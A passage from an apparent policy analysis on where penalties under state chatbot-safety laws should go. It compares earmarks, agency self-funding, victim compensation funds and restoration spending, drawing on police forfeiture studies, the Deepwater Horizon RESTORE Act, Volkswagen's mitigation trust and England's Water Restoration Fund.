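| Payment | Most profitable price | Subscribers | Profit after payment |
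|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11.00 | 9 million | $81 million |
| Fixed $8.5 million a month | $11.00 | 9 million | $72.5 million |
| $1 a month per subscriber | $11.50 | 8.5 million | $72.25 million |

The fixed payment does not affect the price. The provider owes the same amount whatever it charges, and if a higher price were more profitable, it would already be charging it. The payment per subscriber raises the cost of serving each customer, so the provider raises its price by 50 cents and loses half a million subscribers.

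Even though the provider in this example raises its price, its profit falls by slightly more than it would under the fixed payment, and its customers lose money too. But if many competing providers with thin profit margins all had to pay the same charge, they would raise their prices by almost $1, and their profits would hardly change. If only one of them had to pay, it could not raise its price much without losing customers to the others.

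Passing the cost on to customers weakens deterrence most when a settlement covers a whole industry, as in the 1998 tobacco settlement. Its payments depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, and the companies raised their prices soon after signing. Many chatbots are free, so providers might respond to a similar charge by showing more advertisements or offering less for free.

A payment linked to sales does little to make a product safer, because a provider with a safe chatbot pays as much per subscriber as one with a dangerous chatbot. The payment mainly discourages people from using the product. That makes sense for cigarettes, because every pack does some harm, but less sense for a chatbot that harms some users and helps others. California's penalty per affected child gives a better incentive, because a provider can avoid it by obeying the law.

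### Do earmarks make higher penalties possible?

Supporters of earmarks can accept these points and still argue that an earmark makes the penalty larger. Legislators who would reject a large fine as a way of raising revenue might vote for it if the money went to suicide prevention, and companies might find it awkward to lobby against such a fine. If an earmark doubled the penalty, the company's cost would rise by 58% even if it could deduct the whole payment, so deterrence would be stronger.

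The first chatbot laws give little support to the claim that earmarked penalties are larger. For a provider with 100,000 young users, the yearly maximum is $5.475 million under New York's 2025 law, which earmarks the money, and could reach $2.5 billion under its 2026 law, which doesn't. Colorado's law has no earmark and California's SB 1119 doesn't appear to have one, but both allow penalties of more than $1 billion for the same provider.

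These comparisons are weak evidence because the laws differ in many other ways. New York's legislators might have chosen an even lower penalty in 2025, or none, if the money had gone to the general fund. Rhode Island's law and Illinois's SB 3384 also combine an earmark with a low daily maximum, but their sponsors copied the daily penalty from New York, so neither adds much independent evidence. A survey could test the claim more directly by describing the same penalty to everyone, telling half that the money would go to crisis lines and half that it would go to the general fund, and comparing how large a fine each group would support.

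## Does the destination change what enforcers, legislatures and victims do?

A company may not care whether its penalty goes to a crisis line or to the attorney general's office, but the attorney general probably does, as do the legislators who write next year's budget, the services that hope for a grant and the people the chatbot harmed. Their decisions help determine *p*, the chance that the company ever has to pay.

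### Agencies that keep what they collect

American prosecutors once earned a fee for each conviction, and tax collectors kept part of the taxes they brought in. Most of the country had replaced these payments with salaries by about 1900, largely because people feared that officials paid by results would be overzealous. *For-Profit Public Enforcement* (Lemos and Minzner, 2014) argues that agencies can still have a profit motive. A large penalty doesn't raise a government lawyer's pay, but the lawyer's agency may be able to use the money to hire more staff.

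Many state attorneys general can keep part of what they win. When Lemos and Minzner wrote, Kansas put 20% of its attorney general's antitrust recoveries into a fund for the office, and Nevada put 50% of its recoveries from unfair trade cases into a similar one. Since 1996, money from federal health care fraud cases has paid for further investigations of such fraud. DeMuth and Greve (2016) describe a wider trend of federal agencies financing themselves, though they call their account "sketchy and tentative" because reliable data are scarce.

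An agency that keeps the money should bring more cases, according to Lemos and Minzner, because each case then brings in money and costs no more to pursue. It should also prefer penalties to injunctions, since injunctions bring in no money. Suppose the provider with 10 million young users, which earns $20 million a year from a forbidden feature, offers either to pay $15 million and keep the feature or to pay $5 million and remove it. Under the Illinois bill that would give enforcers 75% of penalties, the attorney general's office would receive $11.25 million from the first offer and $3.75 million from the second. Under the first offer, though, the company would recover its payment from the feature within nine months.

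Sending the money elsewhere does not remove an agency's motive to seek large penalties, because they also improve its reputation. A record fine is easy to understand, while the violations an agency prevented cannot be counted. All 19 press releases that the SEC issued in 2011 and 2012 about resolved enforcement cases gave the sum, and 14 put it in the headline. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, the federal mine safety agency cited its penalty totals when it asked Congress for money. The workplace safety agency, which had not had such a disaster, did not mention its own totals. New York's attorney general would likewise get good publicity from a large penalty under Article 47, even though all the money would go to suicide prevention.

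An agency gains more reputation from announcing a penalty than from collecting it. The SEC imposed more than $480 million in penalties between 1997 and 2002 and had collected only 40% by 2003. If a company has a 10% chance of a $5 million penalty and expects to pay 40% of it, the expected cost is $200,000 instead of $500,000. An agency that kept the money it collected would have more reason to pursue unpaid penalties.

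Letting agencies keep penalties may also help when they enforce too little. In 2008 Congress raised the maximum penalty that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could collect from one violator from $1.25 million to $15 million. The commission's total penalties rose from $3.7 million that year to $9.8 million in 2009, then averaged $4.9 million over the next three years. Lemos and Minzner suggest that the commission might have used its new power more if it could have kept some of the proceeds. A high maximum in an AI law could go unused if the enforcer has neither the staff nor a reason to seek it.

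The theory is plausible, but Lemos and Minzner knew of no study that had tested whether such funds lead civil enforcers to bring more cases. The best evidence on enforcement to raise revenue comes from policing.

### Evidence from the police

Under American civil forfeiture laws, the police can seize cash or property they suspect is connected to a crime, often without the owner being convicted. Maine sends the proceeds to its general fund, but most states let the police keep at least half. Fines and forfeitures equaled 15% of the average police department's operating expenses in 2012, according to *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019).

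Their study covers 31 million arrests by 4,874 departments in 36 states between 2002 and 2012. The researchers tested whether local budget deficits had a different effect on arrests where the police could keep forfeiture proceeds. If the police were trying to raise revenue, their arrests should respond differently to a deficit in those states. Simply comparing arrests between states with different forfeiture laws would be misleading, because those states also differ in other ways.

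Arrests of Black and Hispanic people responded to local deficits differently depending on whether the police could keep the money. In states where they could not, a deficit equal to 10% of spending was associated with about 12% fewer drug arrests of Black people, perhaps because departments had less to spend. In states where they could, there was no such drop. Arrests of Hispanic people showed a similar pattern, while drug arrests of white people did not respond to deficits in either group of states. The paper describes this as an increase in arrests, but its estimates fit better with departments maintaining the arrests that bring in money when budgets are tight.

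Other results support the revenue explanation. Arrests for drunk driving followed the same pattern as drug arrests, as did seizures of cash and cars from Black and Hispanic people. Arrests of Black and white people for violent crimes, which bring in less money because courts usually punish them with prison, showed no similar effect. The study is limited because it measures deficits for counties instead of individual police departments. It may also understate the effect, since police in strict states could keep some money by working with federal agencies.

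Enforcers who pursue revenue may have less time for other work. *Exploitative Revenues, Law Enforcement, and the Quality of Government Service* (Goldstein, Sances and You, 2020) found that police solved violent crimes at lower rates in cities that relied more on revenue from fines. These cities may differ in other ways, so the study does not prove that relying on fines lowered the rates.

An attorney general who sues a chatbot company resembles the police in one important way. Victims or their families report most murders and burglaries, but almost nobody reports drug possession, so the police choose how hard to look for it. Few users will report that a chatbot failed to remind them it is not human, so an attorney general has similar freedom to decide which violations to pursue.

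Police and attorneys general pursue very different targets. A driver who loses $800 in cash rarely hires a lawyer to get it back, and the police have the money the same day. A provider with $50 billion in revenue can fight for years, and the attorney general may have left office before it pays. Voters elect most state attorneys general, who may therefore care more about a popular case than a profitable one. The police evidence supports the general point that enforcers respond to money, but it is a poor guide to how strongly they respond in corporate cases.

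If the office did choose cases for the money they bring in, it might avoid large companies. Suppose an office that keeps 75% of its penalties could sue ten small providers, spending $100,000 on each case and settling each for $400,000. It would spend $1 million and receive $3 million. It could instead spend $3 million suing one large provider, with a 25% chance of winning. If the most it could win was $5.475 million, which is New York's maximum daily penalty applied for a year, its expected share would be about $1 million, so it would expect to lose about $2 million. If the law set penalties per child and the maximum was $500 million, its expected share would be almost $94 million. Letting an enforcer keep penalties could therefore worsen the effect of a low cap, by steering the enforcer away from the companies with the most users.

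### When legislators cut the regular budget

New York's fund law does not stop legislators from cutting other spending on suicide prevention when penalty money arrives, and economists would normally expect them to make such cuts. *Does Earmarking Matter?*, a study of state lotteries, explains why. States already spend far more on schools than lotteries bring in, so earmarking lottery profits for schools does not force legislators to spend more. In theory, an earmarked dollar should so have the same effect on school spending as any other dollar of lottery profit.

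*Finders Keepers* (Baicker and Jacobson, 2004) compared how much the police seized in a county one year with how much the county gave them the next, allowing for crime, unemployment and lasting differences between counties. The police could normally keep up to 80% of what they seized through a federal programme. For every dollar seized this way, counties cut the police budget by an estimated $1.55 across the country and $1.31 in a sample of five states. Counties are unlikely to have taken away more than the police had seized, and the estimates are imprecise, partly because the paper had to divide regional seizure totals among counties by population. They are best read as a cut of about a dollar for every dollar seized.

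Counties moved most of the money to courts and prisons. They cut police budgets by more when they were short of money, and then spent more on welfare. Seizures under state programmes led to smaller cuts, of 25 to 40 cents per dollar seized, which were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Police made more seizures where counties let them keep the benefit, and Baicker and Jacobson (2007) report in *Finders keepers*, the published version, that the drug arrest rate rose too. An attorney general's office would have little reason to chase penalties if legislators cut its regular budget by the amount it collected. But Lemos and Minzner point out that cuts can also make an agency more dependent on penalties. Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year, with $7 million from the legislature and $3 million from penalties. If legislators then provide only $6 million, the agency needs $4 million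 in penalties to avoid losing staff.

Earmarking worked better for lottery money. Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, compared states with lotteries, 16 of which reserved the profits for schools, and found that each earmarked dollar raised school spending by 50 to 70 cents. *Does Earmarking Matter?* estimated that an earmarked dollar of lottery profit raised school spending by about 36 cents more than an unearmarked one.

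| Earmarked money | Estimated extra spending per dollar |
|---|---|
| Federal forfeitures, for police (Baicker and Jacobson) | About nothing |
| State forfeitures, for police (Baicker and Jacobson) | 60 to 75 cents, but imprecise |
| Lottery profits, for schools (Evans and Zhang) | 50 to 70 cents |

One possible reason for the difference is that state legislators themselves reserved the lottery money for schools, and would have to explain to voters why school budgets fell. Counties had made no such promise to the police, because federal and state laws gave police the forfeitures. A state fund for suicide prevention is more like the lottery, since the same legislature creates the earmark and writes the budget. If the lottery estimates applied, a $10 million penalty would add $5 million to $7 million to suicide prevention spending. But if the state passed the money to a crisis centre that also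 relied on a county grant, the county could cut its grant, as counties cut their funding for police.

Visibility could also reduce a program's other funding. Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker, in *The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, suggest that a well-known education lottery might persuade voters that schools already have enough money, which would let legislators move other funds away. A chatbot law that directs fines to suicide prevention could give voters the same impression about suicide prevention, even if no provider ever pays a fine.

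An earmark can also change who gets help without changing the total much. *Supplement or Supplant?* (Bell, Wehde and Stucky, 2020) found that lottery earmarks for higher education slightly raised overall funding and greatly increased scholarships for students with good grades, but reduced aid for low-income students. Similarly, a state could spend chatbot fines on an online safety campaign while spending less on a hotline.

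### Rules against replacing money

Legislators can try to stop earmarked money from replacing ordinary funding by adding a maintenance-of-effort clause, which lets a government use the money only if it keeps up its own spending. The required level is usually what it spent in an earlier year or its average over several years. For example, Louisiana's legal support fund, which receives part of the money the state's attorney general wins, "shall in no way be used to displace" ordinary funding below the current year's level.

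Such a clause in a state law has the same weakness as the one in New York's anti-stigma fund, because legislators would have to enforce it against themselves. Baicker and Jacobson called similar clauses in state forfeiture laws "clearly unenforceable". Lemos and Minzner doubted that budget writers would ignore money an agency already had.

A state can also obey the clause and still replace its own money with penalties. Suppose it spends $20 million a year on suicide prevention, the clause forbids any cut, and the cost of the same services rises by 4% a year. After five years the services cost $24.3 million. The state could keep spending $20 million and use penalties for the other $4.3 million, although it would probably have paid more itself without them. It could also cut spending in the year before the baseline is set, or start counting its existing school counsellors as suicide prevention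 staff.

The clause works better when an outside body controls money that the state wants. A state that accepts a federal block grant for community mental health must normally spend at least its average for the previous two years. If it spends less, the federal government can reduce the grant by the shortfall. No outside body could do this to a state that misused its own penalty fund. Legislators could still make cuts easier to notice by requiring the state auditor to publish each year the total spending on the service, adjusted for inflation, and the amount that came from penalties. States' spending of tobacco and opioid settlement money has raised the same problem on a much larger scale.

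### Services that live on fines

Even if legislators never cut the regular budget, a service that relies on penalties has an unstable income. The largest American example is the Crime Victims Fund, which Congress created in 1984. It receives criminal fines from people and companies convicted of federal crimes, and no ordinary tax money. Most of its spending goes to domestic violence shelters, rape crisis centres and similar services through grants to the states. Since 2000, Congress has capped how much the fund can spend each year and kept the rest for later.

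| Financial year | Money received | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2017 | $6.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 2018 | $0.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 2019 | $0.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2020 | $0.5 billion | $2.6 billion |

A few corporate cases cause most of the swings in the fund's income. In 2017 a court fined Volkswagen $2.8 billion for crimes connected with cheating on emissions tests, more than six times the fund's income the following year.

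The cap was supposed to protect services from these swings, and for a few years it did. In 2018 the fund could spend $4.4 billion, about ten times what it received that year, because it had savings from earlier years. But the savings ran down, and Congress reduced the cap to $1.35 billion in 2024, almost 70% below its peak. It rose again to $1.9 billion in 2025. Organisations that had hired counsellors with the larger grants had to find other money or let people go. California's 2024 budget used $103 million from general taxes to replace part of the lost penalty money.

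Congress also has a reason to set the cap low. Under its budget rules, money that stays in the fund can count as a saving, which can allow more spending on unrelated programmes in the same bill.

Victim services that rely on fines also have an interest in how prosecutors punish companies. Before 2021, prosecutors often ended corporate criminal cases with agreements that avoided a conviction, and the money went to the Treasury's general fund. Victims' organisations campaigned for a change, and in 2021 Congress redirected the money to the Crime Victims Fund. Shelters that rely on the fund lose income when companies stop committing crimes or when prosecutors choose prison sentences for managers over fines for the company.

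A crisis line that relied on chatbot penalties would probably be worse off, because its income might come from only one or two companies. A state could reduce this risk by spending each penalty slowly. It could spread a $25 million payment over five years at $5 million a year, or invest it and spend only the returns, which at 4% would provide $1 million a year indefinitely. Either method would give legislators more time to divert the money to something else.

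### Separating what the company pays from what victims get

People harmed by a chatbot often have the best evidence, such as the conversation itself. But if the penalty goes to a hotline or the general fund, they have little reason to file a complaint or give the state their private messages. If fewer victims come forward, the state finds fewer violations. If the chance of a penalty fell from 10% to 8%, the expected cost of New York's maximum yearly penalty would fall from $547,500 to $438,000.

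Large payments to victims can attract too many lawsuits. In 1991 the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che proposed a solution they called decoupling, in which the law sets the amount the defendant pays separately from the amount the plaintiff receives. The defendant's payment affects how careful companies are and the plaintiff's award affects how many people sue, so a single amount generally cannot be right for both.

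Suppose a chatbot injures 1,000 people and each lawsuit costs the two sides $10,000 in total. The table compares an ordinary award of $30,000 with a decoupled system.

| | Ordinary damages | Decoupled damages |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays per case | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Victim receives per case | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Victims who sue | 400 | 200 |
| Company pays in total | $12 million | $12 million |
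| Victims receive in total | $12 million | $4 million |
| State receives | Nothing | $8 million |
| Legal costs | $4 million | $2 million |

The company pays the same damages, so it has about the same reason to be careful, and society saves $2 million in legal costs. Polinsky and Che concluded that the defendant's payment should be as high as possible, because fewer lawsuits can then produce the same deterrence. But victims receive $8 million less, although the state could spend its share on treatment. The two sides also have a reason to settle privately to avoid the state's share, as they do under split-award laws for punitive damages.

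The same reasoning can support paying victims more than the company pays. If a violation causes a small loss to each of many people, hardly anyone will sue, and a larger award could prompt enough claims to deter the company. Many chatbot users seem closer to this situation. A civil penalty that goes to the state is the most extreme form of decoupling, since the company pays and the victim receives nothing.

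Two federal agencies bring cases themselves and use the penalties to pay victims. The SEC gained this power in 2002, when Congress let it add civil penalties to disgorged profits in a Fair Fund. Congress extended the power in 2010 to cases with no disgorgement, and the SEC still has it in 2026. The SEC sets up a separate fund for the investors harmed in a case and works out each person's share of the loss. Law professor Urska Velikonja counted more than 240 such funds between 2002 and 2013, which distributed over $14 billion.

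An agency still has a reputational interest in winning large sums when the money goes to victims. The SEC told Congress in a budget request that it had returned $2.2 billion to investors in the 2010 financial year, twice its own budget. But reputation may be a weaker incentive than keeping the money. Lemos and Minzner cite research by the law professor Michael Selmi, who found that public agencies enforcing civil rights laws pursued smaller cases than private lawyers and won less. The money in those cases went to the victims, and Selmi thought the agencies' lack of a financial stake helped explain the result.

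The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices lenders and other financial companies, pools penalties from all its cases in its Civil Penalty Fund. A penalty on one company can therefore compensate another company's victims, which helps when the company that harmed them cannot pay. The bureau has sometimes asked courts to impose a $1 penalty on a bankrupt company, because even a token penalty makes the company's victims eligible for payments from the fund. In December 2024 it announced payments of $1.8 billion to 4.3 million people whom a group of credit repair companies had charged illegal fees. The companies had filed for bankruptcy, but the fund had money from other cases, including a $1.7 billion penalty that Wells Fargo had agreed to pay in 2022.

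The legislature lets the bureau spend the money on consumer education and financial literacy only if the bureau cannot find the victims or paying them is impractical. A chatbot law could set the same order, with fines going first to injured users and then to suicide prevention.

The CFPB fund can spend what it already holds, but it needs new penalties to help the victims of later cases. In 2025 the bureau's new leaders dropped many cases and tried to lay off most of the staff, and Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve for its operations by almost half. The bureau was still fighting in court over the layoffs at the start of 2026.

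Chatbot injuries would be harder to compensate this way than illegal fees, because they are harder to value. A fund could simplify this by refunding subscriptions automatically and paying for treatment when a user or parent sent in a bill. It would also need to contact people without revealing to others in their household that they had talked to a chatbot about suicide.

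## What happened when environmental penalties were tied to restoration?

Environmental regulators have spent penalty money on repair for longer than anyone has under a chatbot law, and in far larger amounts. The largest case began on 20 April 2010, when a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killed eleven workers and started an oil spill that lasted almost three months.

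### A penalty per barrel

Under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, the government can seek penalties for an oil spill of up to $25,000 for each day or up to $1,000 for each barrel. If the spill resulted from gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the limit rises to $3,000 a barrel. By 2010, inflation adjustments had raised the two per-barrel limits to $1,100 and $4,300.

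BP and the government therefore fought over how much oil had escaped. In January 2015 Judge Carl Barbier found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf, fewer than the government's estimate of 4.09 million. Barbier had already ruled that BP was grossly negligent before the blowout, so the maximum penalty was $4,300 per barrel, or $13.7 billion. It would have been $17.6 billion on the government's estimate, according to JURIST's *Federal judge reduces maximum fine for BP oil spill* (2015).

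The maximum penalty for the same spill at $25,000 a day for 87 days would have been about $2.2 million, even if the well had leaked ten times as much oil. The table applies the per-barrel rates to three spills.

| Spill | Barrels | Maximum at $1,100 | Maximum at $4,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citgo refinery, Louisiana | 54,000 | $59 million | $232 million |
| Exxon Valdez, Alaska (at 2010 rates) | 257,000 | $283 million | $1.1 billion |
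| Deepwater Horizon | 3.19 million | $3.5 billion | $13.7 billion |

A barrel is only a rough measure of harm, since oil that reaches a marsh usually does more damage than oil that stays far out at sea. But a penalty per barrel gives a company a reason to limit a spill that has already started. Barbier did not count the roughly 810,000 barrels that responders collected before the oil could enter the sea, which lowered BP's maximum penalty by almost $3.5 billion. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to stop a leak, but not to catch oil in the meantime. Similarly, a penalty per child gives a provider a reason to protect as many children as it can while it repairs a faulty chatbot.

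BP settled before Barbier set a penalty. It agreed to pay $5.5 billion, or about $1,700 a barrel, the largest civil penalty in the history of environmental law according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*. The government accepted less than it might have won in court, though Barbier later wrote that BP's efforts to limit the damage would probably have earned it a significant reduction in the penalty.

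The penalty was a small part of what the spill cost BP. By early 2015 the company had spent or set aside more than $42 billion for clean-up, compensation and other fines, according to Scientific American's *BP's Fine for Gulf of Mexico Spill Capped by Ruling*. The well's owners had saved about $13.5 million through the shortcuts and errors that Barbier linked to the blowout, and BP's 65% share was almost $9 million. If those decisions added a one in a thousand chance of a blowout, the expected penalty would have been $5.5 million, less than BP saved, but these other costs would have added about $42 million to the expected loss. A company that calculated correctly would have spent the money on safety. BP's managers may have underestimated the risk or never calculated it, and a larger penalty would not necessarily have corrected either mistake.

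Judge Barbier set a penalty for Anadarko, which owned 25% of the well but had no control over the drilling and was not at fault. Anadarko asked for a nominal sum, arguing that because of newer laws on clean-up and compensation, the penalty no longer served to repair damage. Barbier rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015) because the money would go to restoring the Gulf and responding to future spills. He held that only punishment and deterrence could justify a severe penalty, but repair could justify a smaller one against a blameless owner. Anadarko had to pay $50 a barrel, or $159.5 million, about 4.5% of the maximum penalty.

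### How the Gulf states spent the money

Penalties for oil spills normally go into the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays for responses to spills across the country. In July 2012 Congress made an exception for Deepwater Horizon with the RESTORE Act, which sends 80% of the Clean Water Act penalties to the Gulf Coast and the other 20% to the trust fund. The Gulf's share of the penalties on BP, Anadarko and the rig's owner, Transocean, comes to about $5.3 billion before interest. Congress passed the act two years after the blowout, so it cannot have affected how BP drilled the well.

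The act divides the money five ways. The U.S. Treasury's *Gulf Coast Restoration Trust Fund* (2026) lists how much had arrived by April 2026 and how much the agencies in charge had committed to grants or transferred.

| Share of the fund | Who chooses the projects | Available | Committed or transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | The five Gulf states, in equal shares, with some money going to counties and parishes | $1.33 billion | 62% |
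| 30%, plus half the interest | A council of the five states and six federal agencies | $1.32 billion | 52% |
| 30% | The states, by a formula that reflects the spill's impact | $1.14 billion | 80% |
| 2.5%, plus a quarter of the interest | A federal science programme | $186 million | 47% |
| 2.5%, plus a quarter of the interest | Research centres in the five states | $186 million | 46% |

Sixteen years after the spill, almost $1.6 billion of the money received was still uncommitted. BP pays in yearly instalments until 2031, which causes some of the delay but does not explain why money already in the fund is uncommitted. The council did not approve its first list of projects until December 2015. It had awarded only $254.9 million by the end of the 2019 financial year (RESTORE Council, 2019) and about $1.3 billion by September 2025.

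Some places committed their money much more slowly than others. By April 2026, Mississippi had committed 83% of its equal share and Texas only 42%, while four Florida counties and six Louisiana parishes had committed nothing. Delay may be acceptable for a marsh, which needs surveys, permits and engineering before construction starts, but it would be much worse for a crisis line.

The link between the projects and the injury is loose. The council's own projects include a living shoreline in Pensacola Bay, Florida, and the filling of old canals at Jean Lafitte in Louisiana. But U.S. Treasury's *RESTORE Act* lists job creation, state parks, ports, and the promotion of tourism and Gulf seafood among the things states can spend their equal shares on. Tourism and fishing did suffer after the spill. In an article on the Mobile Bay National Estuary Program's website, a spokesman for Biloxi, Mississippi,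 used the same reasoning to defend a new baseball stadium as a way to draw people to the waterfront. The broader the permitted purpose, the easier it is for an official to fit an existing plan into it. Rhode Island's chatbot law could have the same problem, because it describes the use of the money only as "suicide prevention programs".

Auditors have found few serious problems with the RESTORE Council's accounts. In 2025 the council received its eleventh clean audit opinion in a row, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Financial Report* (2025). The Treasury's deputy inspector general warned, however, that the council's small staff had a growing workload. The equivalent of 23 full-time employees oversaw about $1.2 billion in grants and agreements, and they completed eight financial desk reviews and six site or virtual visits during the 2025 financial year. Some local recipients had weaker systems.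 St. Bernard Parish in Louisiana, for example, lacked some of the financial controls that federal rules required, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *St. Bernard Parish's Internal Control over Federal Awards*.

These audits check whether recipients followed the rules, not whether the Gulf recovered or whether states cut their own spending in response. *Ten years of Gulf Coast ecosystem restoration projects since the Deepwater Horizon* (Diefenderfer, McKinney and colleagues, 2022) counted more than 570 projects under way or complete by the end of 2021, funded by 18 streams of settlement money. No regional body was responsible for judging their combined effect. Small projects may also have effects too small to measure. For example, farm pollution from far upstream creates a low-oxygen zone in the Gulf every summer. Iowa alone would have to treat about 90% of its row crops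 to help shrink the zone measurably, and it had treated 3%.

The earmark keeps the money for restoration, but it doesn't ensure that any particular project is finished. In addition to the penalty, BP agreed to pay $8.1 billion in natural resource damages, which officials must spend on restoring what the spill injured. Louisiana planned to use some of this money to reconnect the Mississippi River to its wetlands. In July 2025 it cancelled the project, citing a suspended federal permit and continuing lawsuits. By then it had spent $618.5 million of a $2.26 billion budget, according to NOAA's *Louisiana Moves to Terminate Mid-Barataria Sediment Diversion Project* (2025). The unspent money stays available for other restoration in Louisiana, so legislators cannot move it to roads or tax cuts. Fortune (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the state would have to return what it had already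 spent.

### Projects instead of penalties

The RESTORE Act required a vote in Congress, but enforcers can sometimes direct money to repair by negotiating a settlement. MOEX, which owned 10% of the well, settled in February 2012, before the act existed. It paid $45 million in civil penalties to the federal government and $25 million to the five Gulf states. It also agreed to spend at least $20 million on supplemental environmental projects, which a company carries out in return for a smaller penalty. MOEX's projects were meant to protect the coast and its habitats, so the money went to the region the spill had damaged.

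The EPA's policy requires a project to relate to the violation, a connection lawyers call a nexus. Projects usually meet this requirement by reducing the same kind of pollution or protecting the same community. A company that polluted a river could earn a penalty reduction by restoring the river's banks, but not by paying for a sports hall.

Critics object that these projects let officials bypass Congress, which decides how to spend civil penalties paid to the Treasury. If the government accepts a smaller penalty because a company has funded a project, they argue, officials have in effect spent public money without Congress's approval. Supporters reply that the money was never public, because the company spent its own funds under an agreement, and that people living near the pollution would otherwise get nothing.

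The Justice Department has changed its policy on settlements that fund outside groups or projects several times. In 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions barred most settlement payments to outside groups, and in March 2020 the department's environmental lawyers stopped agreeing to supplemental projects. The Biden administration withdrew the 2020 policy in 2021 and allowed payments to outside groups again in 2022. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi restored the ban on most of these payments, with an exception for those that directly remedy the harm. The RESTORE Act stayed in force throughout because it is a statute. The federal policy does not bind state attorneys general, who have brought the largest public cases over chatbots and social media. They could still negotiate payments for mental health services, but their successors could abandon the practice.

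The settlement over Volkswagen's diesel cars shows how closely restoration projects can match the harm. Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests, and its cars released far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the law allowed. Under agreements from 2016 and 2017, the company paid about $2.9 billion, separately from its civil and criminal penalties, into a mitigation trust meant to offset the excess pollution. The trust divided the money among states mainly by how many of the illegal cars were registered in each. States could use it to replace old diesel trucks, school buses and ferries, and could spend up to 15% on chargers for electric cars.

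The trust reduced the same pollutant in the states where the cars had added it. It did not compensate people the fumes had made ill, because nobody could tell which cases of asthma the cars had caused. Chatbot settlements may face the same difficulty when a product has raised the risk of self-harm across millions of users. A fund for adolescent mental health, divided among states by the number of young users, would be a reasonable equivalent to the trust, but it would be harder to decide how large it should be, because distress is harder to measure than tonnes of gas.

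Volkswagen also had to invest $2 billion over ten years in charging stations and other support for electric cars. Its subsidiary, Electrify America, owns the stations and charges drivers to use them. The investment may have made transport cleaner, but it also gave Volkswagen a business in a growing market. Suppose a chatbot provider agreed to spend $100 million on an AI counselling service that it would own. If the service later earned $60 million in profit, the settlement's net cost to the provider would be $40 million. An enforcer can avoid this by requiring the company to pay an independent organisation.

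### England's Water Restoration Fund

In England, fines on water companies at first went to the Treasury. These companies are private regional monopolies, and many have broken the law by releasing sewage into rivers and the sea. In 2022 the government promised to spend the fines on repairing the environment, and two years later it opened a fund to do so. According to *Launching our Water Restoration Fund* (2024), published by the environment department, Defra, the fund pays for local projects with money that previously returned to the Treasury.

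The government invited bids for the first £11 million in the fund and awarded just over £10 million to 51 projects, including restored floodplains and water quality assessments, according to the UK government's *Water company fines fund local restoration projects*. In the summer of 2025, after reports that the Treasury wanted to divert later fines, Defra said more than £100 million would go to environmental projects, according to the Diss Express, a local newspaper.

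| When the fines were paid or due | Amount | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2022 | Not part of the scheme | The Treasury |
| April 2022 to October 2023 | £11 million | The Water Restoration Fund |
| October 2023 to October 2025 | £29 million | Other programmes for rivers and polluted mines |
| Later | Not yet known | The government will decide after companies pay |

A minister told Parliament in June 2026 that the £29 million was all the government had received in those two years (Parallel Parliament, *Water Restoration Fund*, 2026). Thames Water accounts for most of the gap between the money promised and the money received. The regulator Ofwat fined it £122.7 million in May 2025, but the company was so short of money that Ofwat let it pay a fifth first and the rest later, which delayed money the government had earmarked for restoring rivers.

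The link between the money and the injury also became weaker. The Water Restoration Fund paid for projects in areas that the companies had polluted. Part of the £29 million went instead to a programme that treats water from abandoned metal mines, a source of river pollution unrelated to sewage. Defra already ran some of the programmes that received money, so the fines could replace money that it would have spent anyway. Some of the spending seems to be new, such as a doubling of the money for local river partnerships.

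England's ring-fence is an agreement between departments. Baroness Hayman, another minister, explained in Parallel Parliament's *Water Companies* (2026) that fines still go to the Treasury, which then gives Defra money for the projects it has chosen. The law does not reserve a fixed share for rivers, whereas the RESTORE Act sends 80% to the Gulf. When asked in June 2026 whether the government would publicly track the fines, the minister named the programmes but did not promise a tracking system, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the Treasury has kept any of the money.

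Under an enforcement undertaking, a company that has broken environmental rules offers to fund improvements instead of paying a fine, so the money doesn't go to the Treasury. Water companies agreed to pay a record £8.5 million this way in the year to March 2026, up from £2 million two years earlier, Karma Loveday reported in the *Water Report*. More than half came from Severn Trent and went to local charities such as the Trent Rivers Trust, to improve rivers affected by its wastewater. This spending was much more closely linked to the damage than the mines programme was, but some campaigners criticised the charities for accepting the money. A charity that relies on a polluter's payments may find it harder to criticise the polluter. A suicide prevention charity that accepted money from a chatbot company would risk the same loss of independence.

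### Levies on a whole industry

A government can also raise money for repair before harm occurs, by charging the whole industry a levy. Congress did this for toxic waste in 1980, when it created the Superfund programme. Taxes on crude oil and certain chemicals, and later on the income of large companies, went into a trust fund. The EPA could use the fund to clean up sites whose polluters were bankrupt or unknown, or to clean up a site first and then sue the companies that had contaminated it.

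Congress let the taxes expire at the end of 1995. The fund's savings lasted several years, and then ordinary taxpayers paid most of the cost. GAO found that the programme's inflation-adjusted yearly funding fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013, and that the EPA completed fewer clean-ups. Congress revived the chemical taxes from July 2022 and the oil tax from January 2023, at 16.4 cents a barrel.

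The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund's main source of income has been a tax on oil, most recently 9 cents a barrel. It also receives penalties and the costs that the government recovers from polluters. The tax and the penalties are both charged per barrel of oil, which makes them easy to compare.

| | Oil spill tax | Clean Water Act penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Refiners and importers | The owner or operator responsible for a spill |
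| Rate | 9 cents on each barrel received or imported | Up to $1,100 or $4,300 on each barrel spilled |
| When the money arrives | Throughout the year, while the tax is in force | After a settlement or judgment |
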